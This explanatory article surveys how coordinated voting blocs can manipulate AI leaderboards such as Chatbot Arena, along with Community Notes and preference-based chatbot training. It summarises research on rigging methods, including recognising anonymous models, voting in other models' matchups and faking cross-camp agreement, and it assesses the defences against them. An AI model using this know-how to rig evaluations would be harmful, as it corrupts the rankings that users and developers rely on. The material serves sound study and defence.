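The two deletions are a worst case. Someone who deleted two votes at random would have about one chance in 1.65 billion of picking that pair. Huang and colleagues also ran 100 trials in which they deleted a random 1% of the Arena votes, about 575, and the leader stayed the same in 77 of them. In the other datasets, random deletions of 1% never changed the leader.

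Confidence intervals help guard against reading too much into a tiny lead. Arena has also published ranks in which a model's position is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, so models with overlapping intervals can share a place. Under this rule, changing which models were in first place required deleting 29 votes, still only 0.05% of the total.

A ranking that depends on two votes isn't evidence of a voting bloc. The method finds the most influential votes but doesn't examine who cast them, and two strangers could easily have made the same kind of mistake. Huang and colleagues also applied the method to basketball results, where removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team. Game results aren't votes, so a bloc cannot explain that change, which happened because the top teams were close together.

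The test can also miss a bloc that has already changed the ranking. If thousands of coordinated votes give a model a large lead, reversing the order takes many deletions, so the ranking looks robust.

The deletion test shows how little coordination it might take to flip a close contest. If A leads B by 5,001 votes to 5,000, deleting two of A's votes puts B ahead, and so does adding two votes for B. But coordinated voters on Arena can't choose which models they compare or know how everyone else will vote in the meantime.

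### Careless votes and coordinated votes

Coordinated votes add up instead of mostly cancelling out, as careless votes do. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) compared the two in an early simulation using the same public set of Arena votes. They chose three models that have long since been superseded. In one test they replaced 10% of the votes with random ones, and in the other they simulated a developer trying to promote its own model in 10% of the data.

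| Model | Original rank | With 10% random votes | With 10% adversarial votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama 2 13B | 39 | 34 | 28 |
| Mistral 7B | 36 | 41 | 29 |

The random votes moved one model up five places and another down five. Random voting doesn't favour any model, so these movements are probably due to chance in a part of the ranking where scores are close. If A normally beats B 60% of the time and coin tosses replace a tenth of the votes, A's expected share falls to 59%, so A should still rank above B. The three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the votes, so chance could easily have affected their ranks.

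The adversarial votes moved all three models up, except when only 1% of the data was adversarial. At that level, two models rose by two or three places and the third fell by two, an effect that was hard to distinguish from chance.

Zhao and colleagues also looked at whether disagreement could identify careless voters. They asked four computer science students to assess answers to open-ended questions, with clear guidelines and unlimited time. The students' agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27. If conscientious raters disagree this much, a platform can't assume a vote is careless just because it differs from others.

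### Why votes and interactions give different costs

A coordinated voter who supports one model has to wait until that model appears. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* therefore counts votes and interactions separately. A *vote* is a choice the attacker submits after recognising the target model, and an *interaction* is any prompt the attacker enters, whether or not a vote follows.

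*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates both for an offline copy of Arena with about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. The simulated attacker recognised the target model 95% of the time, an accuracy the researchers had reached for most models in separate tests. They recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 interactions and noted when the target reached the intended place.

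| Change in rank | Votes | Interactions | Votes as a share of the model's earlier votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 | 3.8% |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 | 3.5% |
| 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 | 4.0% |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 | 0.7% |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 | 6.6% |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 | 15.6% |

The number of interactions is usually around 65 times the number of votes. If the site draws pairs at random from 129 models, a given model appears in 2 of every 129 contests, or about one in 65. The same campaign to move a model from fifth place to first can therefore seem small when measured in votes (3,127) or large when measured in interactions (206,000).

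The effect of a bloc's votes depends on how many votes the model already has. The 3,127 votes were only 0.2% of all the votes in the simulation but 6.6% of the target's own earlier votes. The third-placed model was hard to move because it already had 77,509 votes. The last-placed model had 2,443, so a few hundred new ones made a large difference. The paper's summary that a move of one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes is too simple, since it took 3,125 to push the third-placed model down to fourth and 1,236 to raise the fourth-placed model to third.

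These totals don't apply directly to today's Arena. If the gap between two models stays the same but each has ten times as many sincere votes, a bloc needs ten times as many votes to reverse their order. A smaller gap would reduce the number needed.

The site also doesn't draw models uniformly. In its September 2025 policy, LMArena said it showed public models more often if they had high scores or wide confidence intervals. A bloc needs fewer interactions to cast each vote on a model that appears more often, but because of the reweighting described earlier, each vote in a frequently drawn pair should count for less.

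### Votes between other models

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked whether coordinated voters could raise a model's ranking by voting in contests that did not include it. They used about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models and added rigged votes only to an offline copy of the data.

Because Bradley–Terry scores are linked, a bloc can change a model's rank by voting on matchups between other models. Suppose a bloc supports model T, and one of its members votes for A over B. The vote raises A's score, which makes T's past results against A look better, and lowers B's score, which makes T's past results against B look worse. If T has met A and B equally often and all three are equally strong, these effects cancel and T's score hardly changes. But if B was just above T in the ranking, B's fall can still move T up a place.

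In the first tests, the simulated voters knew which models they were judging. Over 20,000 contests, they raised their target model by about five places on average if they voted only when it appeared, and by about ten if they voted in the other contests too. The second strategy still raised the target by five or six places when the researchers kept it out of these contests entirely.

The two research groups seem to report very different numbers of votes needed, partly because Min and colleagues use "votes" for what the other group calls interactions. In 20,000 randomly drawn contests among 129 models, a target appears about 310 times. Voters who vote only in those contests therefore raise the target about five places with roughly 310 actual votes. This roughly matches the other simulation, in which 381 votes moved the last-placed model up four places. Voting in every contest gains more places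 per interaction but takes far more votes, which gives the platform more evidence to examine.

Min and colleagues say in their summary that hundreds of new votes are enough to improve a model's ranking. Their detailed results start at 5,000 votes, which raised a model five places on average, or about one place per 1,000 votes. A few hundred votes would probably be enough only for a model whose score is very close to that of the model ranked above it.

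Nearly all these gains came in the middle of the table, where the six main target models started at around 92nd place on average. The researchers also tested 22 other models, which rose by only about two places. Three of them started in the top five, and none of those moved by more than one place. This fits the other simulation, where moving the fourth-placed model to third took 1,236 votes, or about 80,000 randomly drawn contests. Readers therefore can't infer much about first place from general claims about how easily a bloc could move "a model".

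A more realistic test hid the models' names, so the simulated attacker had to work out which models had written the answers. The test used 25 models and about 23,000 votes in English. One version of the strategy raised four target models by an average of about five places, and the other raised them by about three. In a separate test, 100,000 votes from ordinary users reduced the gain by only about one place.

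### How well do defences work?

One of the defences Min and colleagues tested suspended users who made the same non-committal choice many times in a row. Even with a limit of 100 repetitions, this removed about 80% of the gain from the simplest strategy, but it does little against strategies without such an obvious pattern. The user-level tests described earlier also caught some simulated strategies and missed others.

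Another defence discarded every new vote for a model with less than a 30% chance of winning. Coordinated voters still managed to raise their model six or seven places, down from nine or ten without the filter. The filter would also badly distort the results from honest voters. Suppose 1,000 sincere people compare two models, and 750 prefer A. The filter would discard all 250 votes for B, and A would appear to have won every vote.

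Raising the cost of taking part may work better than judging individual votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* breaks the cost of a campaign into three parts:

total cost = accounts needed × price per account + interactions × price per interaction + one-off preparation

Counting interactions rather than just votes matters most when safeguards make each interaction expensive. Without safeguards, one account is enough and interactions cost almost nothing, so the total is about the $440 that the researchers estimate for preparation. If a platform allowed 100 interactions per account, 206,000 interactions would require 2,060 accounts. If it rejected repeated prompts, the researchers estimate that each interaction would cost about $2.20, for a total of about $453,000. Multiplying $2.20 by only the 3,127 votes would give about $6,900.

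Arena has long had some of these protections. In late 2024, Zhao and colleagues listed its defenses as commercial bot detection, a daily limit on votes from each internet address, checks for unusual voters, and filters for low-quality data and very common prompts. They still submitted votes automatically on the live site that October, in a test with 100 queries. They voted only for ties to avoid promoting any model. A tie counts as half a win for each side, so it isn't perfectly neutral, but 100 ties would have had a negligible effect among the site's two million votes.

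Both groups that ran the larger simulations warned Arena before publishing. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, which some of Arena's developers co-wrote, reports that by January 2025 the site was adding login and another bot test. The $440 estimate was therefore never the cost of a campaign on the live site. These accounts of Arena's checks are well over a year old, so they can't show how much a campaign would cost today.

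Requiring voters to log in could shrink an organised bloc but also make the ratings less representative. People may behave differently when they are no longer anonymous, and some may stop voting, which could leave the platform with voters who are less like the target population.

### Has anyone rigged a leaderboard?

The evidence for vote rigging on major AI leaderboards comes from simulations and small tests, not from a documented campaign. In January 2025, Arena said it was not aware of any attempts to manipulate its ranking. Unverified claims of scripted voting circulate online, but even if someone did submit automated votes, Arena may not have counted them, and they may not have changed the ranking.

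The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that nobody has tried to manipulate a leaderboard with coordinated votes. A successful group would try to make its votes look ordinary, and outsiders usually can't tell which votes came from the same person. The simulations show that a bloc could change a ranking under certain conditions, but not how often anyone tries.

In the best-known controversy over gaming Arena, Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4 that ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta had tuned this version to appeal to human voters, and the public release lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style. Unlike manipulation by an organised bloc, this did not involve rigged votes, and the people who voted for the model may all have been sincere.

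Arena's policy, updated in April 2026, requires a company that tests a model before its release to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can be evaluated again.

A developer can also gain an advantage without any coordination among voters, by choosing which scores to publish. The Decoder recounts accusations from 2025, which Arena's operators disputed, that large companies could test many versions privately and list only the best. If ten equally good versions each have a score with a standard error of 5 points, the highest score will be about 8 points too high on average. That is slightly more than the 7-point gap between first and second place in the Arena ranking described earlier.

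Open product reviews are much easier to influence than blind comparisons because reviewers know which product they are rating and can go straight to its page. If a chatbot app has 10,000 ratings averaging 4.5 stars, and 1,000 users in an organised protest each give it one star, the average falls to about 4.2. On Arena, the same 1,000 people would have to encounter the chatbot's model among many others and recognise it before the site revealed its name.

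Mass one-star reviews can show that an organised group is angry, but they don't show that the group could change a blind leaderboard. Users campaigning to bring back a retired model also can't vote for it, because it no longer appears. They could vote against its successor if they recognised its responses. They might also sincerely favour other models that write in the style they miss, and would then form a voting bloc without organising.

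## Which ways of combining ratings limit a bloc, and at what cost?

An evaluator can reweight ratings so that an over-represented bloc counts only in proportion to its share of the target population, but must first identify the bloc's members and find out what that share is. Medians and bridging need neither step, but both can also discount a sincere minority. No known method stops every organised bloc, and choosing any method involves deciding how much the aggregate should reflect the views of people who disagree with the majority.

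### Whose ratings should count, and for how much?

Researchers disagree about whether to count every rater equally. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) do so, aiming for the chatbot behaviour with the highest average benefit to the people who supplied the ratings. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences, has a related requirement called *anonymity*, which means that the result must stay the same if two voters swap ballots. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) describe anonymity as standard in democracies but leave open whether it suits AI feedback, since some raters have more experience and some are influenced by others.

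Haghtalab and colleagues think a leaderboard should do more than count ratings equally. They think a large, cohesive group should have enough influence to bring a model it likes near the top, even if a majority would fill all the top places with other models.

On questions of harm, a few people's objections may deserve more weight than everyone else's approval. Eve Fleisig, Rediet Abebe and Dan Klein argue that hate speech detection should depend on whether a statement offends the group it targets, even if few raters belong to that group. The any-violation rule applies the same idea less precisely, since it counts an objection from any rater.

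This choice determines the label for the chatbot's cheerful reply about "the lynching tree". In a target population that is 60% White, an estimated 48% of people would call the reply unsafe, so counting everyone equally makes the label "safe". If the judgement of the people it concerns most takes priority, the label is "unsafe", because 70% of Black raters objected. Haghtalab and colleagues' principle doesn't help here, because two factions can't share a yes-or-no label the way they can share the top three places of a ranking.

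Rules that give priority to reports of harm are also the easiest for an organised bloc to exploit. Under the any-violation rule, one dishonest rater on a panel can get any harmless answer labelled unsafe.

### Post-stratification

Post-stratification keeps everyone's ratings but weights each group by its share of the target population. In the earlier example, a bloc made up 5% of the population but 15% of the rater pool, and 39% of the pool called an answer unsafe. In a pool of 1,000 raters, that could mean 135 of the bloc's 150 members and 255 of the other 850 raters said "unsafe".

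Each member of the bloc gets a weight of 5/15, or one third, and everyone else gets 95/85, or about 1.12. The weighted number of "unsafe" verdicts is 135 × 1/3 + 255 × 95/85 = 45 + 285 = 330, or 33%, which is the population's true figure.

The correction reduces precision only slightly here, as the 1,000 weighted ratings are about as precise as 930 equally weighted ones. The loss is much larger when a group is heavily underrepresented among the raters. If a group makes up 20% of the population but only 2% of the raters, each of its raters gets a weight of 10, and the effective sample size falls from 1,000 to about 380.

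Post-stratification formally violates anonymity, because swapping ballots between members of different groups can change the result. But its purpose is to count everyone in the target population equally, so someone who believes in equal counting can support it. A sincere minority gets weight in proportion to its share of that population.

The method depends on knowing the right groups. If the evaluator reweights by age and the bloc's members are spread evenly across ages, the result stays at 39%. If the evaluator identifies the bloc but thinks it makes up 10% of the population, the result is 36%. The vaccine surveys described earlier were far off even after weighting.

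An organised bloc can gain from group weights by lying about which group its members belong to. Suppose a group has only 20 real members in a pool of 1,000 raters but carries 20% of the weight. If 20 dishonest accounts join the pool and claim to belong to that group, they make up about 2% of the enlarged pool but half of the group, so they control 10% of the result.

Conitzer and colleagues propose a version for training chatbots. A developer would train a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer, then average its predictions over an imaginary panel that matches the population. The developer could then state openly whose preferences count, whereas an ordinary reward model reflects the makeup of the rater pool. However, the accuracy of the predictions depends on how strongly those characteristics are related to ratings, and Prolific found that age, country,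 education and ethnicity explained only about 1% of how people judge.

### Limits on each voter

A bloc can also gain too much influence by voting too often. In the earlier example, repeat voting let a bloc of 1% of voters move a contest between two equal models by almost 17 points. If the platform gives each person the same total weight, the bloc moves the contest by only 3.5 points, which is the effect 1% of voters should have.

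A limit on each person's weight treats a sincere minority and a majority alike, but it discards information. Suppose 900 people vote twice each and 100 enthusiasts vote 82 times each, for 10,000 votes in total. If every vote were independent, weighting the 1,000 people equally would reduce the effective sample size to about 2,200. The actual loss would be smaller because one person's votes tend to resemble each other, but it would still widen the margins of error on a crowded leaderboard.

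Per-account limits do not stop a thousand real people from each voting once as a bloc, and someone with many accounts can get around them. Social choice theorists call a rule *false-name-proof* if nobody can gain by taking part under several names. Conitzer and colleagues consider this property important for voting over the internet but irrelevant for a show of hands in a meeting. A platform can approximate it by making accounts harder to obtain. X, for example, requires people who rate its fact-checking notes to verify a phone number, though such checks also keep out some honest people.

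### Medians and trimmed means

A mean lets raters gain influence by exaggerating. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two other people to give it 6. An honest rating makes the mean 5, but a rating of 0 lowers it to 4, which is closer to the 3 this rater wants. The median is 6 either way. If raters only want the final figure to be as close as possible to their own view, nobody can gain by misreporting when the median is used.

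The example also shows a drawback of the median, which does not reflect how much the third rater disliked the answer. On a yes-or-no question, the median is the majority verdict, so it protects against a bloc no better than an ordinary vote does.

A small bloc can also move a median more than a mean when opinion is divided. Suppose 52 raters give an image a harm score of 0 and 48 give it 4, the two ends of the scale. The median is 0 and the mean is 1.92. If five more raters all choose 4, the median rises to 4, while the mean rises only to 2.02. Medians therefore limit a small bloc when the other raters mostly agree, but not when they are split about evenly.

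A *trimmed mean* drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. If 90 raters score an image 1 and ten score it 4, the mean is 1.3. Dropping the top and bottom tenth leaves only scores of 1. That is the right result if the ten were an organised bloc, but trimming removes all the evidence of harm if they were the only raters from the group the image mocks. The calculation is the same in both cases because it uses only the scores.

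Trimming doesn't correct unequal recruitment either. In the pool where 39% of raters say "unsafe", a 10% trim lowers that share to 36%. But it would also lower a correct figure of 33% to 29%, because trimming reduces any minority's share.

### Separate results for each group

An evaluator can avoid the problem of weights by publishing a separate result for each group. An over-represented bloc then affects only its own group's result, if its members share the attribute used to form the groups. Readers can also see a sincere minority's view, which an overall average can hide.

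Smaller groups have larger margins of error. If an evaluator takes 1,000 votes that are split 50-50 and sorts them into ten groups of 100, the margin grows from 3 points overall to 10 in each group. An organised bloc also needs fewer members to dominate a small group. Twenty accounts are 2% of an electorate of 1,000 but 20% of a group of 100.

A developer with separate results still has to decide which single model to release. Conitzer and colleagues compare the problem to a group choosing a restaurant, who can split up if they disagree strongly. Different groups could also have different AI systems, but this might divide people unnecessarily. A national government choosing one system for all its citizens would not have that option.

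### How Community Notes separates approval from viewpoint

Bridging produces one result for everyone but rewards approval from people who usually disagree. The largest working example is Community Notes, in which users of X write short notes correcting misleading posts and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain the formula behind it:

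predicted rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The algorithm infers raters' viewpoints from the ratings alone, by finding the values that best reproduce all of them. People who rate alike therefore get similar viewpoints. The last term is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way, so it accounts for support that comes from agreement with the note's side. X normally publishes a note only if its helpfulness, the part of its support that the other terms don't explain, is above 0.40.

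For a single note, the calculation amounts to drawing a straight line through its ratings, plotted against the raters' viewpoints. The line's slope is the note's slant, and its height at viewpoint zero, minus the baseline, is the note's helpfulness. Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of −0.5 and 20 have +0.5, all are equally lenient, and the baseline is 0.17, about its value on X.

| | Approval among the 80 | Approval among the 20 | Overall approval | Helpfulness |
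|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0.33 |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.53 |

Note A's line falls from 1 to 0, so its height in the middle is 0.5 and its helpfulness is 0.5 − 0.17 = 0.33. Note B's line is flat at 0.7. X would therefore publish note B, although it is less popular. If the larger camp had 800 members instead of 80, note A's approval would be 98%, but its helpfulness would still be 0.33.

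The example leaves out the fitting procedure's penalty on large values. The procedure penalises a high helpfulness value five times as heavily as a large slant (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*). When only one camp has rated a note, the algorithm therefore tends to attribute much of the support to slant.

An evaluator could score AI models or their answers in the same way. An over-represented bloc at one end of the scale would gain little from its numbers. A sincere minority couldn't be outvoted, but it also couldn't get its own favourite approved without support from the other side. Reports of harm that come mainly from one group would also lose weight. The scoring would attribute the objections to the lynching reply, for instance, partly to the raters' viewpoint.

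Community Notes also models disagreement along only one dimension. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X's documentation says that this is to avoid overfitting and that X expects to add dimensions as the data grow. Selvam and colleagues say that the single dimension usually corresponds to political orientation, and that extra ones might make the algorithm reward agreement between people who differ only in their taste for humour or writing style. For chatbots, differences in taste may be the ones that matter. If the main divide among raters is political, a bloc that likes long answers could have members on both sides, and its support would look like broad agreement.

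Requiring agreement across camps leaves many items undecided. Of the 1.85 million notes written by January 2025, X labeled 7.9% helpful and 4.0% not helpful, while 88.1% still needed more ratings. In Truong and colleagues' simulations, the algorithm usually left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished, even when every rater was honest. When each of 2,000 simulated raters judged every one of 2,000 notes, it left only 1.3% unpublished. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from having few ratings per note, and leaderboards usually have few ratings per item too.

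### Polis and Collective Constitutional AI

Polis, an online tool for large public discussions, applies bridging to groups instead of a continuous scale. Participants write short statements and vote on one another's. The software sorts people into opinion groups by their votes, then gives each statement a score called *group-informed consensus*. For each group, it divides the number who agreed plus 1 by the number who voted plus 2, then multiplies the results across groups. The added 1 and 2 keep a handful of votes from producing an extreme score.

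Suppose one group has 100 voters and another has 20. If 90 voters in the first group and 10 in the second agree with a statement, its score is 91/102 × 11/22 = 0.45. If 70 and 14 agree with another statement, its score is 71/102 × 15/22 = 0.47. The second statement scores higher even though only 70% of all voters agree with it, compared with 83% for the first.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans used Polis to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The organisers selected statements by group-informed consensus, and Anthropic trained a model on the resulting principles. Polis sorted participants into two opinion groups, but the groups agreed on most statements, so the project was a weak test of whether the method can bridge opposed camps.

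Multiplying the groups' scores protects minorities because any group can lower a statement's overall score. It also gives an organised bloc a reason to become a separate group. If the software recognised a third group in which only 5% agreed with a statement, the statement's overall score would fall by about 95%, however small that group was.

### How coordinated raters get around bridging

A bloc can attack a bridging system by blocking items that deserve approval or by faking agreement. Truong and colleagues studied blocking by running X's published algorithm on about 1.84 million simulated ratings from 10,750 raters on 20,000 notes. Some raters marked down helpful notes with a particular slant and rated other notes normally.

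When about 20% of raters did this, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes they targeted, while other notes were hardly affected. Suppressing 90% of the targeted notes required between 5% and 19% of raters. The required share was lowest when the honest raters were polarised or chose notes according to slant.

Community Notes has a filter that should catch such people. It removes raters if fewer than two thirds of their ratings match the algorithm's final decisions. In a related test, simulated saboteurs marked down helpful notes of every slant. The filter worked while they were few but failed once they reached about 12%, because by then they had changed the decisions used to judge them. Any quality filter that judges raters against the pool's own consensus could fail in the same way.

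The June 2025 dataset contained 1.15 million raters, so 5% would be about 58,000 people. A bloc that targeted only a few notes would need far fewer members. The simulation left out some of X's other safeguards, so it measures the weakness of only the core algorithm and its filter.

Selvam and colleagues studied false agreement, in which a few accounts lift a note over the publication threshold because their past ratings make them appear to hold opposing views. A large unanimous camp can't do this by itself. In simulations with real data, fewer than ten coordinated ratings could lift as many as 10.7% of the notes with below-median scores over the threshold. The figure was 7.0% when the accounts were restricted to the range of viewpoints that simulated accounts had reached. So few ratings could not lift any note that scored low enough to count as "not helpful".

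Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes at xAI, and X introduced a safeguard before they published. The system now recalculates a note's score using only ratings that X requested from contributors, and it holds the note back if the result differs too much from the original score. A bloc's members therefore have to be among the contributors X asks. If X asked a random 1%, a bloc would need about 100 times as many accounts. This defence doesn't penalize unusual opinions, so a sincere minority keeps its proper weight. Arena has a similar protection because its visitors can't choose which models they compare.

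Another defence is to give some raters more influence than others. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) points out that the standard model treats all raters alike after accounting for viewpoint, and proposes giving more weight to people whose ratings respond to a note's estimated quality. On notes with many ratings, this method matched the standard model's accuracy with 26–40% fewer ratings, and simulated attacks moved its scores much less. However, raters no longer count equally, and people who sincerely have an unusual idea of quality could lose influence along with careless and dishonest raters.

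### Local stability

Haghtalab and colleagues set a minimum level of representation for rankings. A list of the top *k* models is *locally stable* if, for each excluded model, at most 1/*k* of users prefer it to every model on the list. For a top three, the limit is one third.

In the divided electorate introduced earlier, 40% of users prefer model f to each of a, b and c, the top three in the Bradley–Terry ranking. That list is unstable because 40% exceeds the limit for a list of three, which is one third. The top two, a and b, are stable because the limit for a list of two is one half. If a and b keep the first two places, only f can take third place, because the 40% would still prefer f to any other choice.

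Local stability applies to every cut-off in the ranking, so the longer the list, the smaller the bloc that can claim a place. A group needs more than a third of users to be sure of influencing the top three, but only a little over 10% for the top ten. The guarantee doesn't depend on why people agree, so an organised bloc of 11% would have the same claim to a place in the top ten as a sincere group of that size. If a bloc makes up 25% of the population but 40% of the voters, it gets a place in the top three that its share of the population doesn't justify, so local stability complements post-stratification but can't replace it.

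A test of the new methods used simulated users based on real Arena votes. It covered the 20 highest-rated models and used a separate ranking of them from the votes in each of the 20 largest prompt categories. Each simulated user's preferences resembled one of these rankings. When users kept close to their category's ranking, the Bradley–Terry lists of the top four and top five were unstable. When users varied widely, all the Bradley–Terry lists were stable. The new methods produced stable lists every time. Because the simulation assumed that users form clusters around kinds of prompt, it shows that Arena's method could exclude a large group but doesn't show that it has done so.

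The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. For a list of *k* models, the algorithm provably keeps the dissatisfied share below roughly 16/*k*. For a top ten, that bound is about 160%, so it rules out nothing. The guarantee for full rankings is even weaker.

Their algorithm also needs more comparisons from each voter, and the number grows roughly in proportion to *k*. The average user in *Chatbot Arena*'s early data had only 2.7 conversations. The platform also has to choose each person's next pair of models based on their earlier answers. The method assumes that people's votes always match a fixed order of preference, so it has no defence against false votes.

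### Maximal lotteries and a robust version

Another alternative to Bradley–Terry scores is a *maximal lottery*, which assigns each model a probability instead of a rank. It sets the probabilities so that a model drawn at random from the lottery wins at least half the time against any opponent. If one model beats every other in direct comparisons, it gets 100%. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 80 votes to 20, each model gets a third. Bradley–Terry scores can't represent such a circle of preferences.

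Another advantage, according to Khalaf and colleagues, is that adding a duplicate of a model leaves the other models' probabilities unchanged. Under Bradley–Terry, duplicates can change the ranking, which matters when a developer can enter many similar versions of a model.

An ordinary maximal lottery does not protect a large minority. In the divided electorate, model a beats every rival by 60 to 40, so it receives all the probability. A small bloc can also have a large effect in a close contest, since one extra vote can move all the probability from one model to another.

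To use the *robust lottery* that Khalaf and colleagues propose, the evaluator divides voters into groups and chooses how far the groups' weights might be wrong. The evaluator then finds the lottery with the best result under the least favourable weights in that range. Allowing no error gives the ordinary lottery, while allowing the maximum error means that any group could be the whole population.

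Suppose 60% of voters belong to a group that prefers A to B by 80 to 20, and the other 40% prefer B to A by the same margin. A wins 56% of all votes, so the ordinary lottery always chooses A. Against each group's favourite, A's win rate is 50% in the larger group, where A is itself the favourite, and 20% in the smaller group. The fully robust lottery chooses each model half the time, which makes the average win rate 35% in both groups. The smaller group gains 15 percentage points and the larger group loses 15.

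The trade-off was more favourable on real data. Khalaf and colleagues divided 37,109 Arena votes on 23 models by the language of the prompt, and HUMAINE votes on 15 models by the voter's ethnic group. They held back a fifth of the votes to test the lotteries. As they allowed for larger errors in the weights, the worst-served groups' win rates improved and the best-served groups' fell modestly. On Arena, the gap between the lottery's performance on the votes used to build it and on new votes also shrank, from about 6 points to 2.

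Their evidence that languages disagree about particular models is weaker. In one of the most striking reversals, voters preferred a version of Claude Opus 4 on English prompts but Gemini 2.0 Flash on Chinese, Polish and Russian prompts. But only five votes on this pair came from Chinese prompts and ten from Russian ones, so chance could easily have decided which model was ahead in those two languages.

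In the fully robust version, a bloc gains nothing by making its own group larger, because the groups' sizes no longer matter. A sincere minority gains protection if the evaluator has a label for it. But an organised bloc has a reason to target the smallest group, where a few votes can change the group's preferences and therefore the lottery for everyone. Making the method robust only to small errors in the groups' weights reduces both this risk and the protection for minorities. Leaderboard users would also have to accept a set of recommended models with probabilities instead of a ranking.

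Conitzer and colleagues suggest something similar for individual chatbot answers. A voting rule could choose several responses that together represent what people want, and the chatbot could present them as a list of typical answers.

### Can a rule make honesty the best policy?

A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. Suppose 45% of voters favour model A, 35% favour B, and 20% favour C, with B as their second choice. If the model with the most first-choice votes wins, A wins when everyone votes honestly. But C's supporters can make B win by pretending B is their favourite.

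In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that this problem is general. When a voting rule can choose among three or more options, it is strategyproof only if one fixed voter always gets their way. With two options, a majority vote is strategyproof, so a rater who wants an answer labelled unsafe can't do better than voting "unsafe". The theorem doesn't apply to the median in the earlier example because that example restricts preferences by assuming everyone wants the result to be as close as possible to their own rating.

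Strategyproofness ensures only that people report what they want. It doesn't help against people who want the wrong result, such as a company's employees who want its model to come first regardless of how good its answers are.

Kleine Buening and colleagues applied the theorem to training chatbots on human preferences. In one of their examples, an answer has two qualities, such as detail and warmth. One rater values only detail and the other only warmth. Answer *a* has half a unit of each, and answer *b* has three quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth.

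| | Value to the rater who likes detail | Value to the rater who likes warmth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer *a* | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Answer *b* | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 |

If both raters are honest, a system that maximises the average will choose *a*. But the rater who likes detail can pretend to dislike warmth as much as the other rater likes it. The two opinions on warmth then cancel, only detail seems to matter, and the system chooses *b*. The dishonest rater gains 0.25 and the honest one loses 0.50.

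One existing training method estimates each rater's preferences separately and then adds them up. A single strategic rater can provably make its result almost arbitrarily bad, even if everyone else is honest. The proof uses a worst case in which the dishonest rater claims to care intensely about a quality that affects nobody's real satisfaction. It doesn't show that one person has damaged a real chatbot or could easily do so.

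Making the system fully strategyproof can greatly reduce the average benefit to raters. With *k* raters, any such method can, in the worst case, choose a behaviour that delivers only 1/*k* of the achievable average benefit, or a tenth for ten raters. This is because, as Gibbard and Satterthwaite found, the method has to follow a single rater or limit itself to two options, and either can be terrible for everyone else.

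The researchers therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof:

1. It estimates from each rater's choices how much that person values each quality, with a margin of uncertainty.
2. It takes the median value for each quality across raters.
3. It chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians that fit the data.

Suppose three raters value more detail at 0.3, −0.2 and −0.2. The average is slightly negative, so a system that uses averages would choose less detail. If the first rater exaggerated and reported 1, the average would become positive and the system would choose more. The median is −0.2 in both cases, so the exaggeration would not change the choice of a system that uses medians. But if the first rater's true value were 1, more detail would be better on balance, and the median system would still choose less. A majority with weak preferences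 can therefore outvote a minority with strong ones, as also happens with medians of ordinary scores.

The method's guarantees assume that a developer can adjust each quality independently, which is often unrealistic. For example, a chatbot can't be very brief and very thorough at once. The guarantees also require a lot of data. Part of the bound on the method's error grows in proportion to the number of raters and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons each one makes. To keep that part constant when the number of raters doubles, each rater must make four times as many comparisons, so the total number of comparisons grows eightfold.

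Strategyproofness in this sense also protects only against one person lying alone. Suppose one rater values detail at 1 and warmth at −0.1, another values detail at −0.1 and warmth at 1, and a third values both at −1. Both medians are −0.1, so the chatbot gives little of either quality. Acting alone, each of the first two raters can raise only the median for the quality they slightly dislike, so neither gains by lying. But if they agree to claim that they like both qualities, both medians become positive. Each then gets the quality they care about along with one they only slightly dislike, while the third rater loses on both.
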